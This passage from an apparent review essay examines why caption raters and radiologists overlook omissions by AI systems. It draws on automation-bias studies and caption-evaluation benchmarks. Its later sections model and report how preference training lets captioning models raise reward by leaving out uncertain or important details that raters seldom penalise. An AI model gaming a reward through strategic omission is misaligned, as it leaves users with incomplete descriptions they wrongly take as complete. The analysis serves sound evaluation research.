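The results don't separate out the findings that the AI missed, so the 89 misses in the last session could include findings that the AI had reported and a reader deleted. Among the novices, misses barely changed between the blank form (37) and the prefilled one (36), while false findings fell from 291 to 161. The AI therefore seems to have helped them mostly to avoid false findings. On its own, the AI scored 0.81, so the readers' corrections made its reports worse on balance. The researchers had introduced it as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers said they had little trust in it.

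The form also turns a silent miss into a false claim about a named thing. If the AI missed fluid around the left lung, the line for that finding was filled in as "none". Like "nothing is on the stove" in an image description, this is a claim that a reader will reach when going through the form line by line.

A closer parallel to the smoking pan is a finding the form had no line for, such as a collapsed lung or abnormal bones. With either version of the form, readers tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the lungs and heart. Khoobi and colleagues didn't test whether readers missed findings in those areas.

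### Draft reports with planted errors

A draft report written in ordinary sentences resembles a caption more than a form does. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers edited reports on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a draft written by GPT-4 or a standard template. The researchers had planted one to three errors in half of the drafts, including false findings and missing ones.

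The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in the final reports that began as drafts and 0.38 in the others. That comes to about eight errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29, which is too few to show whether the drafts did any harm. Acosta and colleagues don't report how many planted false findings and how many planted omissions survived. (Four of the seven also work for a radiology AI company.)

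Two features of the design matter for captions. The software highlighted any text that described an abnormality, so a planted false finding was highlighted, while an omitted finding left only a routine sentence saying that all was normal. Radiologists in the comparison condition started with a standard template that described every organ as normal and therefore missed every abnormality in the scan, so the experiment compared two incomplete texts rather than a text with no text.

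Findings are missing from reports often enough to make this worth testing properly. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a large study, reviewers recorded missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, omission was the most common error in 800 consecutive emergency reports.

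### When the machine reports something false

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, the researchers made up the AI suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale, for each mammogram. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

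| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are large, but nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would produce, and no patient's care depended on the answers. A wrong category can understate the danger or overstate it, so the experiment isn't only about false findings. For a caption rater, the nearest equivalent to a wrong category is a caption that gets an attribute wrong, such as the kettle's colour.

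*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of false findings more directly. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with a commercial AI system's marks and once without. In ten of the scans, the system had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel.

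Without the marks, the three least experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that there was no aneurysm at these harmless spots. With the marks, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 ratings instead of nine. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the marks.

Experience protected radiologists more here than in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a mark is easier to check than a category. A specialist can look at the marked spot and see a loop, but checking a category means judging the whole mammogram again. Sánchez suggests a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors more in detection tasks than in open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested it. Most claims in an image description are as easy to check as a mark, so raters may resist false statements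 better than radiologists resisted wrong categories on mammograms.

An AI's false marks don't always lead readers to raise false alarms. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten breast-screening readers read 60 mammograms without AI, and then again with it six weeks later. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The set included 14 normal mammograms on which the AI had marked something. The typical reader correctly judged three of these normal without AI, and between five and six with it.

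AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that an AI system marked in three places, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did when they could see the marks and scores. A low score next to a suspicious-looking patch may have reassured them.

### When the machine misses something

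Evidence on silent misses goes back to computer-aided detection, older software that marked possible cancers. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the computer's output available. Half of the sets showed cancer, and the output was wrong for an unusually large share of those cancers. Another 19 people then read the same sets without the computer.

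Readers who had the computer's help found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers that the computer had failed to mark correctly. The two groups were made up of different people, so some of the gap could reflect differences in skill. *Automation bias in medical decision making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), a follow-up, focused on cancers that the computer had missed, including cases in which it had marked another part of the mammogram. These last cases are the most like captions, because a description that omits one thing still mentions others.

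Taib and colleagues tested the same readers with and without AI on a set of images that included 14 cancers the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to between five and six.

Readers fixated slightly less often on these mammograms when they had AI, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. That may be part of the reason, but a 6% drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain why readers found little more than half as many cancers. The rate also doesn't show whether they looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

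Readers may instead have become more reluctant to flag a mammogram as suspicious. This would explain why they missed more cancers and cleared more normal mammograms. Everyone read without AI first, so something other than AI could have made them more reluctant, but a larger study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, shows the same pattern. Radiologists assessed 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, they found 75% of the cancers instead of 81%, and correctly cleared 86% of the normal mammograms instead of 67%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

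The signal detection measures introduced in the previous section can separate the two effects. From these figures, the radiologists' ability to tell cancers from normal mammograms, $d'$, rose from about 1.33 to 1.75 with AI. Their reluctance to raise an alarm, $c$, rose from about −0.2 to 0.2, so they went from leaning towards an alarm to leaning against one. With the higher $d'$ and their original $c$, they would have found about 86% of the cancers. These totals combine cancers that the AI flagged with cancers it missed, so they can't show that the absence of a flag caused the shift in $c$.

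By analogy, a caption rater with only a vague impression of smoke might take the text's silence as a reason to dismiss it.

### Why can overall accuracy hide the problem?

AI can improve detection overall while making people worse at finding what it misses. Suppose a machine misses a proportion $m$ of the abnormalities. If radiologists working with it find a proportion $a$ of those it reports and a proportion $b$ of those it misses, they find

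$$D=(1-m)\,a+m\,b$$

overall. In an invented example, radiologists working alone find 80% of abnormalities of either sort. With a machine that misses one in ten, they find 95% of what it reports but only 40% of what it misses. Their overall detection rate rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 89.5%, even though they now find half as many of the machine's misses.

This may be why large trials show much better results than the experiments above. Sánchez describes a trial in which Swedish radiologists screened about 106,000 women with or without AI support. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). These would include some that both the AI and the radiologist had missed. Taib and colleagues, by contrast, chose a set in which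 the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers.

Image descriptions may resemble that test set more than the Swedish trial. The kitchen description omits ten of its 20 facts, so $m$ is 0.5. With the same invented values for $a$ and $b$, the overall rate falls to 67.5%, below the 80% that people would manage alone. If the description omitted only a quarter of the facts, the rate would be about 81%, roughly the same as for people working alone. Nobody has measured $a$ and $b$ for caption raters, but the calculation shows why drafts that help radiologists may not help caption raters.

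### What marks do to the search

Accurate marks also change where radiologists look. Gommers and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the radiologists spent 5.4 seconds looking at the area of a lesion with AI and 4.4 without it, while their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast with AI and 11.1% without it. Reading time hardly changed. The radiologists also distinguished cancers from normal cases better with AI, so looking at less of the breast did not appear to harm their performance overall.

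Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, asked whether the effect lasts after the AI is removed. Six novices and six experts read 50 chest X-rays before, while and after using AI. The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of 49 squares and recorded the order in which each person looked at them. They compared these sequences using the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, adjusted for length. For example, turning A-B-C-D into A-B-D takes one deletion, so the distance is 0.25 if we divide by the length of the longer sequence. People who follow a consistent routine have low distances.

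The novices' viewing became much less systematic with AI and stayed that way afterwards. The six experts' viewing didn't change significantly, but a modest change would have been hard to detect in such a small group. Going straight to a marked abnormality also makes viewing less systematic, so the change isn't necessarily for the worse. But people who follow a routine look at places where nothing has caught their attention, which is where a silent miss is likely to be.

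### Relying on someone else's report

Radiologists had a similar problem before AI, when they read a colleague's earlier report on the same patient. They call it satisfaction of report when relying too much on that report makes them miss a finding. Burti, Zotti and Banzato (2024), in *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, take the definition from Kim and Mansfield's classification of radiology errors and warn that such a miss can pass from one examination to the next. Satisfaction of report can happen even when the radiologist has found nothing, whereas satisfaction of search, covered earlier, follows the radiologist's own discovery.

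A caption rater is much like a radiologist with an earlier report, because both read someone else's description of an image. But the rater's text describes the image on the screen, while the earlier report usually describes an older scan, so the radiologist has a reason to expect changes.

It may not matter much whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Sánchez reports an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. If the same is true of captions, telling raters that a model wrote the description won't be enough to make them check it independently.

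### What changes for caption raters?

Radiologists train for years to search a particular kind of image, and raters usually don't. In the aneurysm study, expertise protected people from false marks, but the screening readers who overlooked so many of the findings the AI had failed to mark had a median of 14 years' experience. Expertise may therefore help more with judging what a machine points out than with finding what it leaves out. Raters have some expertise too, since almost anyone can recognise a smoking pan and knows that it matters.

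A description should narrow a rater's search less than a visual mark does, because a rater who reads about a kettle has to find it and may see other things on the way. Marks that explain a system's reasoning might also reduce automation bias. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, a simulation with six radiologists, highlighting the areas behind the AI's judgment reportedly cut automation bias from 36.1% to about 17% of the cases with deliberately incorrect AI results. But highlighting the basis for a claim can't help people notice something missing from the machine's findings.

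An omission is also stronger evidence of absence in cancer detection than in captioning. A cancer-detection system is supposed to mark every suspicious area, so an unmarked area is evidence that nothing is there. Many of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study assumed that the commercial system was designed to catch nearly everything and showed little concern about what it might miss. Raters don't expect a caption to mention everything, so they have less reason to conclude that an unmentioned pan isn't smoking. They may still conclude that it isn't important, in which case they won't report the omission either.

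Higher stakes should make people more careful, but perhaps not equally careful about both kinds of error. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark they doubted, because of the legal consequences if they were wrong. If the software misses an aneurysm, there is no mark for anyone to ask about later. Raters could face a similar imbalance if a project audits their work by rechecking the claims in the text, because this could catch false statements they accepted but not omissions they missed.

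## What do studies of caption raters show about missed errors and omissions?

Researchers have had people rate or mark thousands of model-written descriptions, usually to rank the models or test an automatic score. The four projects below show what raters record under different instructions, and some show how often two raters agree, but none directly tested the hypothesis about raters.

An omission appears in such records only if the rater notices it, thinks it worth reporting and has somewhere to report it:

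$$P(\text{recorded}) = n\,w\,f$$

Here $n$ is the chance that the rater notices the omission, $w$ is the chance that a rater who has noticed it thinks it is worth reporting, and $f$ is the chance that a rater who wants to report it can. In two of the four projects, $f$ is zero, so their records would contain no omissions even if the raters had noticed every one.

### Forms with no place for an omission

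Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, had experts label hallucinations in 490 captions, word by word and for each caption as a whole. The labels cover wrong verbs and relations as well as invented objects. Suppose a caption reads "a red kettle by the window", but the kettle isn't red and the image also shows a smoking pan. An expert could label the word "red", but the caption has no word to label for the missing pan, so the labels would be the same whether or not the expert had noticed the smoke.

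The automatic measure tested with these labels has the same limitation. It compares the objects named in a caption with those in human-written reference captions and in an object detector's output. The caption's score is that of its worst match, so leaving out a doubtful object can raise the score, and leaving out a real one normally doesn't lower it. Petryk and colleagues also chose not to penalise vagueness, so "shirt" is fine where a reference has "white shirt". These choices are reasonable for a measure of hallucination, but "a kitchen with a kettle" could get a perfect score for the kitchen photograph.

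If the reference captions and the detector both miss the pan, the measure may also count a correct mention of it as a hallucination. Petryk and colleagues acknowledge that the references have to cover the important details of the image.

Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2025), in *Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions*, collected judgments on a larger scale. Their benchmark, DOCCI-Critique, contains 1,400 descriptions that 14 models wrote for 100 photographs. Five paid online raters judged each of the 10,216 sentences. The interface showed the image and the whole description, with one sentence highlighted. Raters marked the sentence as supported by the image, contradicted by it, unsettled by it, or containing nothing to assess, and they explained each objection. A sentence counted as false if most raters chose "contradicted" or "unsettled".

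The form has no place for an omission, and the effect is easy to see in the ranking of models by how many of their descriptions were entirely correct. The top four were:

| Model | Sentences per description | Correct sentences | Entirely correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 97.1% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 2.0 | 80.4% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.8 | 96.1% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.0 | 95.1% | 64% |

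Sentences by mPLUG-Owl3 were wrong about four times as often as sentences by Gemini 1.5 Pro, but mPLUG-Owl3 still ranked higher because its descriptions were much shorter. If each sentence is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, a description of $k$ sentences is entirely correct with probability $p^k$. This probability is 0.804², or 65%, for mPLUG-Owl3 and 0.951¹², or 55%, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The actual percentages are somewhat higher, probably because errors tend to occur together, but the two models rank in the same order.

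Gordon and colleagues also rank the models by their average share of correct sentences, which puts mPLUG-Owl3 eighth. This measure removes most of the advantage of writing less, but it still doesn't count what a two-sentence description leaves out.

The same problem arises when researchers use such judgments to check repairs. Gordon and colleagues had one model criticise false sentences and another rewrite them. One caption claimed that a young man had one hand on his chin and the other on his jacket, although his hands weren't visible. The second model rewrote this as "He is looking at the viewer." Removing the claim was the right repair here. But if a caption called a blue kettle red, judges who only assess whether the new sentence is true would give the same credit for changing "the red kettle" to "the kettle" as for changing it to "the blue kettle".

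### How many people notice the same false statement?

Gordon and colleagues had five raters judge every sentence, which should show how often people miss false statements. They don't report how often the five agreed overall, but they print two examples with the raters' explanations.

In the first example, a description of a mural says that a racing car has the number 16 on its side and that there is a chequered flag in the background. Two raters objected that the number was on the front of the car, and three objected that there was no chequered flag. Raters had to explain every objection, so the other three apparently accepted the number's position, and the other two accepted the flag. If so, the majority rule classed the sentence about the number as true and the sentence about the flag as false.

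Partial matching would predict this order, because raters accepted a wrong detail of a visible object more readily than an absent object. But this is one mural, which the researchers chose as an illustration. Some raters who accepted the sentence about the number may also have been less strict about what counts as the side of a car.

The other example counts against an earlier prediction. A description says that eight flamingos are lined up, when there are about 11. All five raters objected, and three gave the number as 11, although a rater looking only for confirmation could have counted eight birds and stopped, as with the three cups in the kitchen. Perhaps the birds were easy to count because they stood in a row. It may also be hard to count eight flamingos without noticing that the row continues, whereas a fourth cup could be at the other end of the table.

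Majority voting corrects occasional slips but makes it harder to record things that most people miss. If each rater independently notices a false statement with probability $p$, the chance that at least three of the five do is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

With $p$ = 0.8, the group catches 94% of false statements, more than one person would, but with $p$ = 0.4 it catches only 32%, fewer than one person would. If the form had a place for omissions, it would need a different rule, because majority voting would discard any omission that only one or two raters noticed.

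### Marking what is missing from a text

The raters in Ananthram and colleagues' study could record omissions by highlighting them in an expert's description of the same artwork. Half of the 24 art history students marked both mistakes and omissions for 300 descriptions, four for each of 75 artworks. Each description took 18 minutes on average.

A second student repeated 15% of the tasks. An art historian who writes accessibility descriptions for a museum repeated 20. The researchers measured agreement with a version of the F1 score. They counted two highlights as a match if at least half of the words overlapped. Taking one person's highlights as the standard, precision $P$ is the share of the other person's highlights that match, recall $R$ is the share of the standard's highlights that the other person found, and

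$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| | Mistakes | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students ($F_1$) | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Share of the expert's highlights that students also made | 65% | 93% |

The students highlighted nearly everything that the expert considered an omission, but only about two-thirds of what the expert considered a mistake. The hypothesis predicts that raters who have only a picture and a caption will catch a larger share of the mistakes than of the omissions. The students probably did better on omissions because they could find them by going through the expert's text, just as they went through the model's text for mistakes.

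The gap between the two columns is probably smaller than it looks, because the students marked between 50% and 64% of the expert's text, depending on the model, as missing from the description. Two people who each highlighted a random 55% of the words would have a word-level $F_1$ of about 0.55. Mistakes were rare, so random highlights of them would hardly ever coincide. If we allow for chance agreement, the students may have agreed about mistakes at least as well as about omissions. When the researchers counted a single shared word as a match, agreement on omissions was perfect, mainly because the students had highlighted so much text.

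Even so, random highlighting can't explain how the students found 93% of the expert's omissions, because it would have covered only about 55% of the expert's words.

The students also marked many omissions that the expert didn't. Ananthram and colleagues report an $F_1$ of 0.475 between students and the expert for omissions. Combined with a recall of 0.927, this implies a precision of

$$P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.475\times0.927}{1.854-0.475}\approx0.32$$

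Only about a third of the students' omission highlights matched one of the expert's. The expert had the same two texts on the screen and is unlikely to have overlooked the other two-thirds. The researchers attribute the difference to the students' strictness and the expert's habit of marking sparingly. Some of it may come from how many words each person highlighted for the same omission. Some probably reflects a different view of what the description needed to include, which lowers $w$ and not $n$.

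This study can't show how many omissions the students would have found from the artwork alone, because no comparison group received the same descriptions without the expert's text. The students also had nowhere to mark details that the expert had left out, so $f$ was still zero for those omissions.

### Choosing between two descriptions

Graduate students compared pairs of descriptions for *CapArena* and could declare a tie. They made 6,522 judgments, which took an average of 142 seconds each. The researchers had first asked for scores from 1 to 5, but raters scored inconsistently because most of the descriptions covered the main content of the image.

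A rater may vote against a description because it omits something, but the vote doesn't show which omission mattered, or whether the rater was reacting to a false statement instead. The guidelines also told raters to penalise hallucinations heavily, but let them judge which details were important enough to mention. A rater who followed the guidelines could notice that both descriptions omit the smoking pan and choose between them based on the colour of the kettle.

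The researchers print ten example votes with reasons, most of which concern accuracy. The clearest exception is a vote that favored a description calling the figure in a mural a spiritual figure over one calling it a woman, which was accurate but less informative. Researchers choose examples for clarity, so these don't show how often omissions decided votes.

One of the ten shows how a competing description can reveal an omission. GPT-4o mini described a scrape along the side of a car, while another model described the car as being in good condition. The rater preferred GPT-4o mini's description. Both descriptions gave the rater a reason to inspect the bodywork, one by mentioning the damage and the other by implying there was none.

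The researchers found omissions in human writing in a similar way. GPT-4o's description of a harbour mentioned posters in a building's windows, which the human description had left out. This shows that careful writers can overlook details, but the comparison can't measure how many details raters overlook, because it would not reveal anything that both texts left out.

Without a complete reference, raters might also judge a description's completeness by its length. In *CapArena*, always choosing the longer description matched the human vote 58.5% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a second human. The researchers had told raters to disregard length and to mark down descriptions that were noticeably too long. This doesn't prove a bias, because the longer descriptions may have been more informative.

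The other half of Ananthram and colleagues' students also compared pairs, but they could see the expert's text and answered separate questions about mistakes, omissions and overall quality. Length was unrelated to their judgments about omissions (a rank correlation of −0.002), and they tended to judge longer descriptions slightly worse for mistakes (−0.27). Perhaps the expert's text kept them from confusing length with completeness. But the models and images differed from those in *CapArena*, so the contrast between the two studies is only suggestive.

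These students did take omissions into account when they could see them. They compared descriptions on a scale from 1 (GPT-4o's was much better) to 5 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was much better), with 3 meaning a tie. The average was 3.0 for mistakes, 2.61 for omissions and 2.63 for overall quality, so the overall preference matched the preference on omissions rather than the tie on mistakes. If raters elsewhere give omissions little weight, it may be because they don't notice them or because their instructions favour accuracy.

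The images matter too. Using an object detector, Ananthram and colleagues found fewer than two objects in 64% of *CapArena*'s images, compared with 27% of their own artworks. A photograph with one main object still has details that a description can leave out, but few of them will be in parts of the picture that raters have no reason to look at after reading the text.

### What does disagreement about omissions mean?

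For comparisons, Ananthram and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

| Judgment | Measure | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students highlighting errors, Ananthram and colleagues | $F_1$ | 0.61 | 0.77 | – |
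| Art history students comparing pairs, Ananthram and colleagues | α | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Computing students comparing pairs, Ananthram and colleagues | α | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Graduate students comparing pairs, *CapArena* | Share of votes that agree | – | – | 0.78 |

The measures use different scales, so figures in different rows aren't directly comparable. The 0.78 for *CapArena*, which looks like the best result, includes agreement by chance. Two people voting at random would agree half the time if there were no ties, and correcting for that gives about 0.56. Counting ties as a separate answer reduces the raw figure to 0.68.

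The art history students agreed less about which description had more omissions than about which had more mistakes. Ananthram and colleagues attribute this to having to weigh the importance of many separate errors when comparing two descriptions. It is a better explanation than some students overlooking omissions, because they all had the expert's text, and students with the same kind of text had found nearly all the omissions that the expert marked.

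Suppose one description of the kitchen omits only the smoking pan, while another mentions the pan but omits the worktop, the shelves and the view from the window. Two raters could notice all four omissions and still disagree about which description is better. One might prefer the first because it omits fewer things, and the other might prefer the second because the smoking pan matters for safety.

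Raters can also disagree about the importance of mistakes, so this doesn't fully explain why they agreed less about omissions. One possible reason is that there were far more omissions to weigh. Another is that mistakes are easier to rank, since inventing a person is worse than getting the shade of a coat wrong, whereas the importance of an omission depends on what the reader wants to know.

The difference between the two kinds of error may not be very reliable either. The expert's ratings correlated more closely with the students' for mistakes (0.73) than for omissions (0.50), but the average gap between their ratings was almost the same, at 0.63 of a step on the five-step scale for mistakes and 0.64 for omissions. A correlation can be lower just because the ratings vary less.

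In a later comparison, seven graduate students in language technology judged pairs of descriptions from two versions of one model. They agreed more about omissions than about mistakes, the reverse of the first result. This difference could be chance, since only five of the images had judgments from three people, but the first result also came from a modest number of repeated tasks.

*CapArena* also attributes the remaining disagreements to people's differing views about which aspects of an image to emphasise, not to annotator errors. Differing priorities probably account for much of the disagreement, but votes alone can't establish this, because someone who overlooks the pan will vote the same way as someone who sees it and considers it trivial.

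*CapArena*'s raters agreed 81% of the time when the two models were far apart in the ranking, and 62% of the time when the models were most closely matched. The drop could mean that raters overlooked more details or that they disagreed more about the details they noticed, since descriptions of similar quality tend to differ in small ways that make both more likely.

Scoring precision and recall separately, as Kasai and colleagues did in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021), helps with part of this problem. They also corrected false claims before judging what was missing, as Ananthram and colleagues' students did, to avoid rewarding vagueness. But a recall score doesn't identify which details were omitted, and it may be high because the rater didn't notice the omissions.

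High agreement wouldn't be reassuring either. Suppose two raters each notice a given omission with probability $d$, independently of each other. They agree if both report it or neither does, which has probability

$$d^2+(1-d)^2$$

Two independent raters will agree on 82% of omissions, counting those both notice and those both miss, whether each rater notices nine in ten or only one in ten. Correcting for chance doesn't separate the two cases, because if all omissions are equally easy to notice, the corrected agreement is zero in both. To tell them apart, someone other than the raters has to list what the description leaves out.

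## What does a model learn from raters who miss omissions?

A reward model learns only from what raters recorded. If raters penalise most false statements but few omissions, a model trained against that reward model can score better by leaving out anything it might get wrong.

### When does it pay to leave a detail out?

Suppose a model can either describe the kettle in the kitchen as red or leave out its colour. The model assigns probability $q$ to "red" being right. A false statement receives a penalty $c$ if the rater detects it, which happens with probability $d_1$. An omission receives a penalty $m$ if the rater detects it, which happens with probability $d_2$. A true statement receives no penalty.

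Stating the colour has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,c\,d_1$, and leaving it out has an expected cost of $m\,d_2$. Stating it therefore pays when

$$q > 1-\frac{m\,d_2}{c\,d_1}$$

The formula assumes that leaving the detail out always creates an omission. This is reasonable for a kettle's colour, because every kettle has one, but a kitchen may have no toaster, and then there is no penalty for not mentioning one. For an object that may be absent, the expected penalty for leaving it out is $q\,m\,d_2$, and the threshold becomes $c\,d_1/(c\,d_1+m\,d_2)$.

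The table uses invented values of $c=2$ and $m=1$, with raters detecting 80% of false statements.

| Omissions detected | Threshold for the kettle's colour | Threshold for a toaster |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.875 | 0.89 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

When raters detect only 20% of omissions, the model scores highest by leaving out a colour that it gives an 85% chance of being correct. Training makes high-scoring descriptions more likely, so it should make such omissions more likely even if the model never calculates their benefit.

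The threshold depends on $d_1$ and $d_2$ only through their ratio, $d_2/d_1$. Raters who miss half of the false statements and half of the omissions give noisier judgments than raters who miss nothing, but they create the same threshold.

### Would a preference for longer descriptions cancel this out?

Raters may also like long, rich descriptions, which would push the other way. If each extra detail earns a bonus $b$ whether or not it is true, the threshold for the kettle's colour becomes

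$$q > 1-\frac{m\,d_2+b}{c\,d_1}$$

When raters detect 20% of omissions, a bonus of 0.6 lowers the threshold from 0.875 back to 0.5. With a bonus above 1.4, the model would maximize its expected reward by stating every detail, however doubtful.

There is little evidence for such a bonus. In *CapArena*, the longer description won somewhat more often than not, but it may also have been more informative. In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that their automatic score for descriptions matched human ratings better when it gave credit for true details missing from the human-written reference (a correlation of 0.66 instead of 0.62). This suggests that raters value extra detail, at least when it is true.

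Even a bonus of the right size wouldn't necessarily make a model restore the important details. It can earn the bonus with the claims least likely to be wrong, such as that the worktop is flat, and still leave out the smoking pan.

### Rewarding accuracy and richness

Ye and colleagues cite LLaVA-RLHF and *RLHF-V*, both from 2023, as early projects that relied heavily on people to label responses and correct mistakes. *RLHF-V*'s raters rewrote false segments. Their corrections give a model many examples of claims to avoid but probably few of missing details to add.

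For their own training, Ye and colleagues replaced the human raters with models. A language model split each response into claims, and several vision-language models checked them against the image. One reward model was trained to score responses higher when a larger share of their claims was correct, and a second to score them higher when they made more claims. The researchers then trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on one reward or both, and scored the descriptions it produced out of 100.

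| Reward used in training | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Share of claims that are correct | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Number of claims | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| Both | 34.5 | 37.7 |

Rewarding accuracy alone barely helped, and rewarding quantity alone did a lot of harm. Rewarding both worked much better than rewarding either alone, so a preference for richer descriptions can be useful if something also penalises false claims.

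The score combines precision and recall, so these results don't show how much each one changed. Its version of recall also counts true claims that aren't in the reference, adding them to both the numerator and the denominator. Adding ten pointless claims of this kind to the kitchen description would raise its recall from 8/20 (0.4) to 18/30 (0.6), even though the description would still omit the pan.

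### Fewer false objects, and fewer objects

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B with four public versions of it that other researchers had trained on preferences to reduce hallucination. Each model described 500 photographs. Lee recorded which of a fixed set of object categories each model named, and measured precision and recall separately.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Words | Categories named |
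|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.6% | 80.5% | 76.9 | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 92.6% | 68.4% | 78.7 | 93 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 92.7% | 65.1% | 76.5 | 78 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 88.6% | 66.0% | 75.7 | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 78.5% | 76.2% | 77.3 | 84 | 2.8 |

All four gained precision and lost recall, as one would expect if training had raised the threshold for stating a detail. None improved significantly in F1, which balances the two. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's but named a third fewer categories, so a rater who judged completeness by length would not have noticed the loss.

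Lee tested how much of the improvement could come from naming fewer things by making the original model end its captions sooner, until its recall matched that of each trained model. For RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, shortening the captions reproduced between 58% and 86% of the fall in false object mentions across two sets of 500 photographs. The trained models still made fewer false mentions than the original at equal recall, so they had not just learned to name fewer things.

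Lee also made the three trained models write more. They recovered only 2% to 9% of their lost recall, because about 95% of the extra object mentions repeated categories already named in the caption. Asking for a longer description may therefore not undo the effects of this kind of training.

It is less clear that the models had learned to leave out things they were fairly sure of. On the second set of photographs, Lee looked at the categories that the original model named and these three models left out. Only about 40% of these omitted categories were in the photograph, compared with 73% of all the categories the original model named. Leaving out a detail with a 40% chance of being right is sensible even at the table's lowest threshold, 0.5. Some of the omitted categories were probably much more likely than that to be right, but the average is not evidence of a threshold near 0.875.

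These results also can't show what a model learns from human raters, because all four versions learned from automatic feedback or artificial examples. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and Lee makes no claim about why training had this effect.

Methods for reducing hallucinations differ in how much they lower a model's coverage, the share of the objects in an image that it mentions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), which introduced CHAIR-DPO, reports results on a separate benchmark, AMBER. CHAIR-DPO lowered the original model's coverage from 51.7% to 46.6%, while a rival method, REVERSE, lowered it to 26.9%. REVERSE left hallucinations in fewer captions, 10.2% compared with 14.7% for CHAIR-DPO.

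### Changing the price of a false statement

A newer experiment, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), changed the penalties directly. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model, using a stronger model as the judge. The judge listed differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, checked them against the image and graded the severity of each error. The judge was told to give false statements the most severe grade and missing secondary facts the middle one, so the weights on these grades act roughly like $c$ and $m$.

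| Weight on a false statement, relative to a missing fact | False statements per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1.28 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1.33 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Raising the relative penalty for a false statement by a third cut false statements by 39% and nearly doubled the number of missing facts. Both changes are in the direction the threshold predicts, although the weights also changed other parts of the reward.

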